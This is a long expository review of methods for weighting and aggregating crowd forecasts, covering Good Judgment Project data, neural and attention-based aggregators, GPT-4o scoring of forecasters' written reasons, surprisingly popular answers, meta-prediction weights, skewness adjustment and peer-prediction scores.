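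So 44 of the 54 questions (81%) probably resolved no. Always preferring the forecast with the lower probability of "yes" would have been right on almost every pair from those questions. That rule ignores who made the forecasts, yet it does about as well as the network. The network may not have followed this rule, but its 80% accuracy is not evidence that it recognized skilled forecasters.

The time of the forecast is another easy clue, since late forecasts are usually more accurate. A ranking based on such comparisons will favour people who update late or often.

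If the network had learned only that dramatic events are rare, it could still improve the aggregate on new questions, provided that the crowd overestimates change. It would do so by moving the aggregate toward "no", and a simple correction to the plain average might do the same. The improvement would disappear in a tournament with a different mix of questions. Many first-year questions asked whether a leader would resign or lose office. If they had asked whether the leader would remain in office, a preference for "no" would usually have been wrong.

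### Comparisons that would settle it

One can find out which inputs the network uses by retraining it without some of them and testing each version on questions that opened after all the training questions had closed.

| Version of the network | What the result would show |
| --- | --- |
| Without the forecasters' identities | If it does as well as the full network, individual skill isn't contributing |
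| Without the topic numbers | If it does as well, skill on particular topics isn't contributing |
| With identities and topics but without the forecasts, times and confidence ratings | If it beats selection by past accuracy, it can predict who will do well on a new question |

The last version is the most direct test of Nebbione and colleagues' argument, since it would have to choose people without access to their forecasts. It would probably rank only slightly more than 50% of pairs correctly, but that could still be useful across a large crowd.

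The full network should also be tested against stronger benchmarks, including the project's own weighted formula and an equal-weight average that has been extremized or moved toward "no". If the network beat selection by past accuracy but not the adjusted equal-weight average, there would be no reason to think it had found better forecasters.

Other researchers could run all of these tests, since IARPA (2017) had already announced that the project's data, with millions of forecasts over four years, were public. Training on the first year and testing on the second would remove the leak, but about a hundred training questions would still give the network little data for learning each forecaster's skill by topic.

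Nebbione and colleagues said they would fix the bug in later work and extend the evaluation to all four years. According to Wright State University's record, Springer published the paper in 2019 in a volume of revised papers from a Paris conference. But the copy attached to that record is the October 2018 preprint, with the same footnote. No corrected evaluation seems to have appeared.

### A later network with a cleaner test

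The closest thing to a follow-up came from another group, which worked on IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition. *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* describes a network that also sets weights for each question, but uses all the forecasts at once instead of comparing pairs. The network turns the question's text into a list of numbers, a, and each forecast into another list, kᵢ, based on the forecast, its author and its place in the sequence. The weights are

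weight of forecast i = exp(a · kᵢ / √d) / Σ exp(a · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. A forecast gets more weight when its list matches the question's. People who did well on similar questions should therefore count more on a new one, though the weights can also respond to the forecast itself.

The researchers tested the network on 375 questions with forecasts from 2,240 people and three statistical models. In the first version of the paper, they used cross-validation and never put the same question in both the training data and the test data. This removes the leak that affected Nebbione and colleagues' work. The network's average Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.126, a 17% improvement on the 0.152 from a formula like the Good Judgment Project's.

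The significance test counts questions instead of pairs and gives a p-value of 0.007. But it assumes the questions are independent, and the researchers' map of the questions shows a cluster about the closing price of a precious metal on different dates. Cross-validation could put one of these questions in the training data and the next in the test data.

In the later version, the researchers describe a stricter procedure that retrains the network each time a question closes. But the scores on the 375 questions match the earlier version's to three decimal places, so the new procedure may apply only to the additional test on Good Judgment Project data. In that test, the network scored 0.061 on 277 questions, compared with 0.097 for the median forecast of the top 40% of forecasters. The 0.097 is the researchers' own reproduction of an earlier result, which was published as 0.082. The network's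 lead is 38% over the reproduced figure but 26% over the published one. The researchers did not compare the network with the project's weighted formula on these data, or with Nebbione and colleagues' network on either dataset.

They did run one of the missing comparisons, training the network with and without the forecasters' identities on the questions that had both human and machine forecasts.

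| Forecasts used | Without identities | With identities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People only | 0.152 | 0.149 |
| Statistical models only | 0.160 | 0.159 |
| Both | 0.152 | 0.145 |

Giving the network each forecaster's identity improved the score by 2% with human forecasts alone and by 4% with human and model forecasts together. Part of the 4% may come from telling people apart from models, since *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* reports that adding the models' forecasts helped only when the network had the identities.

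These gains are small compared with the network's 17% lead over the weighted formula, though the two figures come from different sets of questions. Most of the lead probably comes from how the network uses the values and timing of the forecasts, and only a little from information about who is skilled. The researchers did not test the network without the question's text, so even the 2% gain could reflect general skill rather than skill on particular kinds of question.

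## Language-model scoring of written reasons

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project could write down their reasons whenever they made a forecast, but neither Nebbione and colleagues' network nor the later attention network used these reasons. Each reason is about one question, so a reliable way to score reasons would give question-specific weights without splitting anyone's record by topic.

### Counting words

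The first attempts used word lists and simple classifiers. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* compared the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The best wrote longer justifications, hedged more, and wrote more about the past and less about the future. Classifiers that used only the text put people in the right group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

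The same researchers also studied notes in which 19 stock analysts forecast company earnings, comparing each forecast with others by the same analyst. Classifiers separated accurate from inaccurate forecasts 60% to 70% of the time. In these notes, however, hedging went with worse forecasts, perhaps because analysts hedge when they know less. The two datasets cover different subjects, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that language typical of skilled forecasters can also appear more often in an individual's less accurate forecasts.

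In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) trained a program to detect whether forecasters used a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. The program relied on words such as "last", "year" and "average". For example, when asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another used a comparison class, noting that the last such launch was in 2017, which gives a rough idea of how often launches happen. In the Good Judgment Project's data, people who used comparison classes more often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation was 0.18 among paid online workers in a 2019 tournament. In the Good Judgment Project's fourth season, forecasters also ticked a box to say whether they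 had used a comparison class. Their answers had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the program's classifications.

### Sixty patterns and one score

In June 2026, Karvetski and colleagues replaced the word lists with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored each reason on sixty patterns of reasoning. They described each pattern in plain English and predicted in advance whether it would go with better or worse forecasts. For example, they expected better forecasts from Statistical Reasoning, which means using past cases or data such as a base rate, and worse forecasts from Simplification Bias, which means oversimplifying a complicated situation.

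GPT-4o scored each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, and 2 for clear evidence. On the treaty question, a forecaster who writes that the two countries have signed four of the last five agreements they negotiated should get a 2 for Statistical Reasoning and a 0 for Simplification Bias. A forecaster who writes only that the presidents are friends, so of course they'll sign, should get the reverse.

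The project's data contain 424,764 written reasons, but many are stock phrases. "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times. Karvetski and colleagues kept each person's first reason on each yes/no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 forecasts on 368 questions. Half of these reasons had 35 words or fewer. Scoring them all cost about $400.

A regression then turned the pattern scores into one number, called the text score here:

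text score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a reason's score on one pattern, measured in standard deviations from the average. The regression fits the coefficients that best predict forecast-level accuracy, which compares the forecast's Brier score with that of a small crowd. It uses LASSO, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients and sets those of unhelpful patterns to zero. The researchers dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of reasons, and 19 of the remaining 50 had nonzero coefficients.

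The constant b₀ is −0.045, because the average forecast was that much worse than the small crowd. Extreme Confidence has a coefficient of −0.019, so a reason one standard deviation above average on that pattern, and average on the rest, scores −0.064. The largest coefficient, +0.023, is for Forecast and Rationale Align, which measures whether the stated probability fits the reasons. GPT-4o could judge this because it received the probability along with the text, so the text score depends on the probability as well as the writing.

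A second regression predicts a person's accuracy over a season from the average of their pattern scores. In the main analysis, the training and test data for single forecasts had no questions in common, which avoids the leak in Nebbione and colleagues' network.

The method depends on GPT-4o scoring all sixty patterns together. When it scored each pattern separately, only 60% of the scores stayed the same. When asked only whether a forecast conflicted with its reasons, it found clear evidence of a conflict in 497 of 500 cases. The scores were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the output format or shuffled the patterns.

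### One forecast and a whole season

Karvetski and colleagues compared the text score with other indicators by fitting the regressions on one season and applying them to the next. The table shows each indicator's correlation with accuracy, averaged over three pairs of seasons.

| Indicator | Accuracy of one forecast | Accuracy over a season |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text score of that forecast | 0.16 | – |
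| Past accuracy (previous season) | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Person's average text score | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Earlier text methods, person's average | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

In all three pairs of seasons, the text score was the best predictor for a single forecast, and past accuracy was the best for a whole season.

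The correlations in the first column are low mainly because of luck. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.2, the crowd says 0.3, and half of the forecasters say 0.2 while the other half say 0.4. The first half are expected to beat the crowd's Brier score by 0.01, and the second half to do worse than it by 0.03. But the outcome moves each forecast's result by much more than that. A forecast of 0.2 beats the crowd by 0.05 if the event doesn't happen and loses by 0.15 if it does. For both forecasts, the standard deviation due to luck is 0.08.

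The halves' expected results have a standard deviation of 0.02, so even an indicator that always identified the better half would have a correlation of only

0.02 / √(0.02² + 0.08²) = 0.24

Over 50 independent questions of this kind, the standard deviation due to luck falls to 0.08/√50 = 0.011, and the same perfect indicator would reach a correlation of 0.87. The numbers are invented, but they show that a correlation of 0.16 for a single forecast may be fairly close to the ceiling. The difference between 0.16 and 0.13 is still small, as the two indicators explain about 2.6% and 1.7% of the variation.

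### How much of the 0.70 is steady participation

The season column uses an adjusted measure of accuracy:

adjusted accuracy = average standardized score × (questions answered / questions asked)

Suppose two people both average +0.2 in two consecutive seasons, but one answers 90% of the questions each time and the other answers 20%. Their adjusted scores are 0.18 and 0.04 in both seasons, although they are equally accurate. If people's participation is similar from year to year, their adjusted scores will be too, so part of the 0.70 reflects how often people participate.

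Part of it is a real improvement in measurement. Someone who answers few questions has a noisy average. The adjustment pulls that average toward zero, so lucky beginners no longer look like the best forecasters.

Karvetski and colleagues don't report the correlation without the adjustment, and other estimates from the project vary widely. Atanasov and colleagues report 0.38 between consecutive poll seasons, which somewhat understates how much skill persists in the whole crowd. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 0.65 for all forecasters. The adjustment made little difference if 0.65 is the fairer comparison, but a large one if 0.38 is.

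The text score's 0.55 has the same problem. The season regression in this comparison includes the number of questions a person answered as an extra predictor, and the measure it predicts is multiplied by that number. The main analysis did neither, and the text score still had a correlation of 0.51 with accuracy over a season. So without the adjustment, past accuracy might have only a small lead or none. But the text score also has an advantage, because it comes from the season it predicts, while past accuracy is from a year earlier.

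### Choosing ten or twenty forecasts out of thirty

Karvetski and colleagues next tested whether these indicators could improve an aggregate forecast. They included only people with at least five scored questions in the previous season and five written reasons in the current one. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question, provided that all thirty arrived within two weeks of its opening. They then ranked the thirty by each indicator, kept the top twenty or the top ten, and compared their mean or median with that of all thirty.

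Ranking people by past accuracy or by their average text score helped the most. Ranking single forecasts by text score helped little, especially with medians, even though that score was the best predictor of a single forecast's accuracy. The median of all thirty forecasts was generally more accurate than the mean, and fewer ways of selecting forecasts improved on it.

With six indicators, two cutoffs and two ways of averaging, there were 24 comparisons with the full thirty, so one might look significant by luck. A more serious problem is that a person's average text score covers the whole season, including reasons they wrote after the question being forecast, so nobody could have calculated it when the first thirty forecasts came in. Past accuracy comes from the previous season and doesn't have this problem, so the evidence for it is stronger.

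### Why the best predictor barely improved the aggregate

The text score is much better at finding weak forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts by text score into nine equal groups, from lowest to highest. The average result against the small crowd rose from −0.13 in the first group to −0.04 in the third, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Keeping the top ten of thirty therefore means choosing among forecasts for which the score is a poor guide to quality.

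Dropping weak forecasts does help a mean, but a median has already discounted most of them. Suppose nine people forecast an event that doesn't happen:

0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.70, 0.90

The mean is 0.28 and the median is 0.15. If the text score correctly flags the last two forecasts and we drop them, the mean falls to 0.14 and its Brier score improves from 0.080 to 0.018. The median stays at 0.15.

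A person's average text score is more informative near the top. Across nine groups of people, average standardized accuracy rose by 0.24 within the bottom three groups, 0.12 within the middle three and 0.08 within the top three. This probably explains why selecting people worked better than selecting forecasts.

Another likely explanation is that the study measures a forecast's accuracy relative to the crowd. Someone who copies the crowd's median scores zero, which is better than the average of −0.04. Signs in a written reason that the forecaster is staying close to the crowd will therefore predict accuracy. Teaming Agree, which means agreeing with a teammate's point, is one of the patterns with a positive coefficient. But a forecast that repeats the median adds nothing to it, as Budescu and Chen's contribution measure also implies.

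Since GPT-4o received the probability, some of the text score's success may come from the probability. Karvetski and colleagues could have checked this by adding each forecast's distance from the crowd to the table of indicators. Martin describes an earlier study of more than 40 predictors, in which the most useful predictors of events were how extreme the forecast was and how far it was from the consensus, followed by linguistic features of the reasons.

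Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that the most accurate language models don't necessarily make the best ensemble either, because their forecasts can be highly correlated.

### Human readers liked long reasons

In the project's fourth season, other forecasters rated some of the reasons from 1 to 5 for usefulness, following a checklist from the project's training. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with text scores for the 5,190 reasons that had at least three ratings.

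| | Text score | Human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with accuracy of one forecast | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Correlation with accuracy over a season (141 people) | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Length influenced the readers too much. The square root of a reason's word count correlated 0.62 with its rating but −0.03 with the forecast's accuracy. Readers also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign in the regression. They often disagreed, and the correlation between two readers' ratings averaged 0.33.

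The comparison isn't quite fair to the readers, who saw the reason but not the probability. They couldn't notice when someone gave good reasons for doubt and then forecast 95%, which is what the pattern with the largest coefficient measures. The regression also predicted accuracy, which the readers weren't asked to do.

### A test on questions from 2025

GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, and the Good Judgment Project's questions had resolved by 2015. One of them asked whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014. The training data may include the fact that they didn't, and GPT-4o might then give higher scores to reasons that favored the correct answer.

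To test whether memory of the outcomes explained the result, Karvetski and colleagues applied the old regressions, without refitting them, to an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute whose 24 questions resolved in the summer of 2025. Participants forecast quantities by giving a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and the researchers ranked them by accuracy on each question. The text score's correlation with accuracy was 0.16 for single forecasts, compared with 0.19 in the main analysis, and 0.46 for people with at least ten reasons, compared with 0.51. Memory therefore can't explain most of the result. However, the 42,809 reasons cover only 24 questions, so the single-forecast figure is less certain than the number of reasons suggests.

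Human readers' ratings did better this time, correlating at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, slightly above the text score. The text score still correlated more strongly with each forecaster's overall accuracy (0.46 against 0.33). Its earlier large lead over human readers on single forecasts may therefore be specific to the project's ratings.

Karvetski and colleagues tested only correlations in the experiment and did not repeat the aggregation test there, so the evidence that text scores improve an aggregate comes from one tournament.

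### Weights that use both signals

Karvetski and colleagues used each indicator on its own, and only to keep or drop forecasts. They did not try graded weights or weights that combine past accuracy with text scores, and they did not compare their selected crowds with the Good Judgment Project's weighted formula or an extremized average.

The gain in prediction from combining two indicators depends on how much they overlap. If their correlations with accuracy are r₁ and r₂, and their correlation with each other is c, the best weighted sum of the two has a correlation R with accuracy, where

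R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂c) / (1 − c²)

In the 2025 experiment, the accuracy of a single forecast had a correlation of 0.16 with the text score and 0.19 with the human ratings. The two measures had a correlation of 0.26 with each other, so their best combination would reach 0.22. The study doesn't give c, the correlation between the two predictors, for past accuracy and the text score in the project's data. If c were 0.5 for people, their best combination would reach 0.74, compared with 0.70 for past accuracy alone and 0.55 for the text score alone. If c were 0.2 for single forecasts, the best combination would reach 0.19, compared with 0.16 and 0.13 for the two separately. As the aggregation test showed, a better predictor of single forecasts may not produce a better aggregate.

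Weights that depend on written reasons would also give forecasters a motive to write for the score. The project had randomly assigned some people to training in probability, and the 214 new forecasters who received it scored higher than 199 untrained ones on Statistical Reasoning and four other patterns. The two groups were almost equally accurate, at −0.12 and −0.13 on the standardized scale, although a modest improvement might not show up in groups of this size. Training can apparently change how people explain their forecasts without making the forecasts much more accurate.

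Reasons could also show which forecasters rely on the same evidence, which no quality score captures. If A and C both expect the treaty because of the same newspaper report, both could still get top quality scores. *Tell Me Why* (2025) presents a model in which an explanation lets the listener discount information they already have, so the combined forecast counts each piece of evidence once.

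## Finding informed forecasters without a track record

Scoring written reasons still requires resolved questions, because a regression has to be fitted to past outcomes to find which patterns of reasoning go with accuracy. A new panel facing new questions has no such outcomes. Several methods try to identify the informed people using only their current answers or outcomes from unrelated groups. Some look for people who know something about a particular question, so the weights they produce are question-specific. Others estimate who is good in general, as past-accuracy weights do, but without waiting for the outcomes.

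### Asking forecasters how much they know

The simplest method is to ask forecasters how much they know. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project rated their expertise on the subject of each question from 1 (not at all expert) to 5 (extremely expert). Their average ratings had no correlation with their accuracy, but Atanasov and Himmelstein found that people were very consistent in how high or low they rated themselves. A person's average on one random half of the questions had a correlation of 0.97 with their average on the other half.

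As with the widths of forecasters' ranges, comparing people's averages doesn't show whether the same person gives higher ratings on the questions they will forecast better. If each half had about 56 questions, a correlation of 0.97 between halves implies that only about 37% of the variation in single ratings comes from lasting differences between people. The rest is variation from question to question, some of which could be informative. So the result rules out giving more weight to people who call themselves experts, but not to someone's forecast on a question where they rate themselves higher than usual.

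A forecast's distance from 50% is a slightly better sign of confidence. People whose first forecasts were more extreme tended to be more accurate on other questions, with a correlation of 0.15. Item weights in Cooke's Classical Model use a similar signal, the precision of an expert's answer.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Confidence can fail to identify informed forecasters even when everyone reasons perfectly. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, show this by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Most people say yes to both, but the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg. The people who say no to Philadelphia probably know that, but the majority outvotes them, and in the experiment they were about as confident as the people who said yes.

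Prelec and colleagues solve this by also asking each person to predict what share of other people will say yes. The answer that gets more votes than people predicted should be the right one.

They explain why with a model in which each person's vote is like the toss of a biased coin. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20 out of 21 people would say yes. Since it isn't, 2 out of 3 do. Everyone knows these two rates but not which one applies, and before consulting their own memory they give Philadelphia a 7/12 chance of being the capital. Someone whose memory says yes then has a confidence of

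(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3

The same rule makes someone who votes no 5/6 sure of it. To predict the vote, each person averages the two possible rates using their own confidence. A yes voter predicts

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7

or 86% yes votes, and a no voter predicts 5/7, or 71%. With two yes voters for every no voter, the average prediction is 81%. Only 67% actually vote yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

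For Columbia, the model starts with a 1/3 probability that it is the capital, and assumes that 2/3 of people say yes if it is and 1/6 say yes if it isn't. The table compares the two questions.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average probability of yes | 50% | 50% |
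| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions differ only in the predictions about other people. The votes and confidences are identical, so no rule that uses only those can get both questions right. Extremizing doesn't help, since it leaves an average of 50% unchanged.

The method works because everyone's prediction lies between the two possible rates. For Philadelphia those are 67% and 95%, so the actual vote of 67% must be below the average prediction.

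The guarantee requires that people start from the same beliefs, know how others would vote in each case, and update correctly on what they remember. Their private evidence must be independent given the true answer, and there must be enough people for the vote shares to stabilise. They must also answer honestly. Someone could push a favourite answer by predicting few votes for it. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest payments that reward accurate predictions and surprisingly common answers.

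Real people won't meet all of these conditions, but some departures do little harm. The result is the same if people predict the vote only for the case they think more likely. If some people find the prediction too hard and just say 50%, the result moves back toward the majority answer.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, and it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The 490 items include only about 300 different questions, because three groups answered the same 50 questions about state capitals and two groups priced the same 90 artworks.

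The surprisingly popular method reduced errors by 48% on the capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted nearly even splits, so their predictions added little information to the votes. The art questions show the problem with voting most clearly. Given a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knows that expensive art is rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once per voter. The method cut the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

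These questions all had settled answers that some people could know or work out. In a geopolitical forecast, such as whether two countries will sign a treaty, nobody knows the answer yet, and the method can only find the one that the respondents' evidence supports best. Its record on capitals is therefore weak evidence that it would work on such forecasts.

### Turning the second question into weights

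The surprisingly popular method picks an answer without giving a probability or weighting anyone. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd when past performance*, turn it into a weighted average. They ask each person for a probability and for the average probability that other people will give. The weight is

weight of person i = |own forecast − predicted average of others| / sum of these distances over everyone

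Someone who has learned something important expects other people's forecasts to stay closer to the shared starting point, because most of them haven't learned it. Under the model's assumptions, the gap between the person's own forecast and the average they expect from others is proportional to how far private information has moved them from that starting point. Someone with no private information has no reason to expect a gap.

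In the Philadelphia model, yes voters forecast 0.67 and expect an average of 0.60, while no voters forecast 0.17 and expect 0.52. The distances between forecast and expected average are 0.07 and 0.36, so each no voter gets five times the weight of a yes voter, and the aggregate falls from 0.50 to 0.31. In the Columbia model, each yes voter gets twice the weight of a no voter, and the aggregate rises to 0.57. The weights are specific to each question, so the same person can count for a lot on one question and almost nothing on the next.

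However, a crank who knows that nobody shares their strange belief would also get a large weight. The model excludes this case by assuming that people change their minds only for good reasons.

Martinie and colleagues tested the weights on 500 true-or-false science statements at US school level, using 459 online workers who each judged 100. They extremized the weighted average with a = 2.5, chosen in advance from earlier work. Its Brier score was 0.062 better than that of the plain average extremized the same way, and 0.034 better than that of an extremized version of minimal pivoting. Minimal pivoting, a method by Palley and Soll, doubles the average forecast and subtracts the average prediction of others' forecasts. The improvement came mainly from the harder statements, where a few people know more than the rest. Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022), in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, continue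 this work on using predictions about others for single questions.

How much the second question can help depends on how the forecasters' information overlaps. Kong (2024), in *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation*, gives an example with two weather forecasters, one of whom has seen everything the other has and more. One forecasts a 70% chance of rain and the other 30%. If each expects the other to say 30%, the 70% comes from the better-informed forecaster, who can work out what the other knows. In this setting, the second question reduces the distance from the ideal forecast to zero. Without it, no rule can guarantee an expected squared distance below 0.0225, which is like being off by 15 percentage points.

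If the two forecasters instead have independent evidence, the lowest worst case any rule can guarantee without the second question is between 0.0225 and 0.025. With the second question, Kong's best rule lowers the worst case to about 0.0026, or an error of 0.05. But the second question can be useless. Suppose each forecaster sees the flip of a different fair coin, and the event happens if the coins differ. Both will say 50% and expect the other to say 50%, although together they know the answer.

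### A minority that shows up in the forecasts

Tournaments rarely ask people to predict each other's forecasts. Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, look for informed minorities using only the ordinary forecasts. A small group that disagrees strongly with everyone else gives the distribution a long tail on its side, which statisticians measure as skewness. Their formula is

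log-odds of the aggregate = a + b × log-odds of the mean + c × ∛(excess skewness)

Forecasts near 0 or 1 are always lopsided, so excess skewness is only the skewness beyond what is normal for probabilities with the same mean and spread. The aggregate moves toward the minority if c is positive and away from it if c is negative.

Suppose 40 people forecast 0.2 and 10 forecast 0.9. The mean is 0.34, the skewness is 1.5 and the excess skewness is 0.91. With a = −1, b = 4 and c = 2, roughly the values that suited the data, the aggregate is 0.15. If the forecasts had the same mean but no excess skewness, the aggregate would be 0.03.

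Powell and colleagues applied the formula to 462 Good Judgment Project events and to Martinie and colleagues' science statements. They estimated a, b and c on nine tenths of the questions and tested them on the remaining tenth, rotating which tenth they held out.

| Aggregate | Geopolitical events | Science statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Extremized average | 0.061 | 0.107 |
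| Average of the five people with the best past scores | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| Extremized average with the skewness term | 0.046 | 0.098 |

The skewness term cut the error by about 25% on the geopolitical events and 10% on the statements, and it beat averaging the forecasts of the five people with the best past accuracy. That comparison is a little unfair because Powell and colleagues didn't extremize the five-person average. The formula needs past outcomes only to set three numbers, and completely different forecasters can have answered the earlier questions. Powell and colleagues recommend at least 30 past events and 30 forecasts on each.

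The evidence is weaker than the number of events suggests, since three questions appear twice in their list of the 20 on which the two formulas differed most. It is also unclear whether the minority are experts. Forecasters clustered near the right answer could have forecast late, after the news had broken, and the project's recency rule would already favour them. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that an informed minority may not be the cause of the link between skewness and outcomes.

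Their table also makes Martinie and colleagues' result look less impressive. The weights based on predictions about others scored 0.066 better than the plain average, which would put them at about 0.105 on Powell and colleagues' figures. An extremized average that corrected for a general bias toward believing statements did about as well, scoring 0.107. That bias was large, since the average forecast was above 0.5 for about 75% of the statements and only half were true. But the correction relied on 450 resolved statements, which a new panel wouldn't have, and the two studies may have processed the answers differently.

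### Scoring forecasters against each other

When people answer many questions, their answers provide another kind of evidence about their skill before any of the questions resolve. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, score each person against the other forecasters and use the scores to choose whose forecasts to average. Each person has one score for all the questions, so this estimates general skill.

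They compared five scores of two main kinds. The first kind puts a stand-in in place of the outcome. The simplest stand-in is the crowd's own forecast, so a person's score is their average squared distance from it. Surrogate scoring instead draws a yes or no at random according to the others' average forecast, then corrects for how often such a draw is wrong. If it is wrong 20% of the time in both directions, the corrected score is

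(0.8 × Brier score if the draw is right − 0.2 × Brier score if it is wrong) / 0.6

A forecast of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The formula gives −0.26 when the draw is yes and 1.08 when it is no. If the event happens, the draw is yes 80% of the time, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.26) + 0.2 × 1.08 = 0.01, the true Brier score. The correction is right on average, but each score is extremely noisy, so the method needs many questions per person.

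The second kind of score measures how much two people's forecasts move together across questions. If each person leans toward yes on half the questions, and both lean toward yes on 40% of them, they agree on yes 15 percentage points more often than they would by chance (0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5). Informed people should agree with one another because they are all tracking the same truth.

Both kinds rely on two assumptions. The questions must be independent, and similar enough that a person's accuracy on one helps predict their accuracy on another. Forecasters' information must also be independent given the outcome, so that the truth is the only thing that makes them agree.

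The researchers tested the scores on 14 datasets with 50 to 122 yes/no questions each. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and seven from Prelec and colleagues' experiments. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top-scoring people who had answered it, taking 10% of all forecasters or ten people, whichever was more. Across the datasets, the selected groups had average Brier scores of 0.111 to 0.115 on the 0-to-1 scale, depending on which score selected them. The plain average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.145, and an extremized log-odds average scored 0.159.

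Results differ widely between the sources, which the overall figures don't show. The table averages the results across each source's datasets, using the score that did best overall, which is of the second kind.

| Aggregate | Good Judgment Project | Hybrid Forecasting Competition | Prelec and colleagues' data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average, everyone | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.205 |
| Extremized average, everyone | 0.041 | 0.072 | 0.263 |
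| Plain average, selected people | 0.041 | 0.088 | 0.160 |
| Extremized average, selected people | 0.034 | 0.085 | 0.188 |

On the Good Judgment Project's data, selecting forecasters halved the error of the plain average, but extremizing everyone's forecasts also halved it. Doing both improved on extremizing alone by about 16%. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, extremizing everyone's forecasts was better than either version of selection. Wang and colleagues suggest that the competition's forecasters answered too few questions, fewer than 40 on average, for the scores to work well.

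Selection helped most clearly on Prelec and colleagues' questions, where extremizing reduced accuracy because the crowd was so often wrong. It even beat minimal pivoting, which scored 0.211, slightly worse than the plain average, despite using the extra question about other people's answers.

The scores do pick out skilled people. In the Good Judgment Project, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that closeness to the crowd on one half of a person's questions correlated 0.60 with accuracy on the other half, compared with 0.74 for past accuracy. The correlation for closeness was 0.52 when they used only each person's first forecast on a question. All three figures come from random halves of the same seasons, so they probably overstate how well the measures predict accuracy in later seasons. Closeness to the crowd was the best predictor they tested among measures that need no outcomes.

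### Checking whether the probabilities make sense

Coherence weighting gives more weight to forecasters whose probabilities come closer to obeying the rules of probability, so it requires neither known outcomes nor other people's forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.7 chance that two countries will sign a treaty and, asked separately, a 0.5 chance that they won't. The nearest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.6 and 0.4, so the forecaster's incoherence is the distance between the two pairs, √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14.

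Coherence is also a measure of general skill, because it identifies people who handle probabilities carefully, whatever they know about the subject. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that scores on an 18-question coherence test correlated at 0.50 with accuracy across 11 forecasting questions, and scores on a 9-question version at 0.39. Those correlations are higher than most psychological tests achieve, although 11 questions make for a noisy measure of accuracy. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts couldn't be weighted by coherence because the project's website forced each person's probabilities to add up to 100%.

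### The forecaster who alone is right

Scores based on agreement can give a poor result to the person an aggregate most needs. Suppose the crowd says 0.3 and one forecaster correctly believes the chance is 0.8. That forecaster's squared distance from the crowd is 0.25, while someone who copies the crowd gets a perfect 0. Yet the lone forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the copier's 0.41.

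One reply is that this is rare. In the four Good Judgment Project datasets, the majority was on the right side of 50% on 90% to 96% of questions, so someone who dissents only with good reason loses little over a season. That protects the forecaster's score but does little for the aggregate, because weights can add only a little where the crowd is already right and could add most where it is wrong.

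Wang and colleagues' second kind of score works better here because it compares people with each other instead of with the average. If 30% of a panel know the state capitals and the rest make unrelated mistakes, the informed people will agree with each other more than anyone else does. In one set of capital questions that fits this pattern, the majority was right on only 58% of them. People selected by the best of these scores had a Brier score of 0.163, compared with 0.226 for the plain average. Selecting people by their distance from a stand-in for the outcome gave 0.230, no better than using everyone.

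But this works only if the uninformed people are wrong in different ways. In one of the two art studies, where most people shared the belief that expensive works are rare, the groups selected with each of the five scores did worse than the plain average, and worse than always saying 50%.

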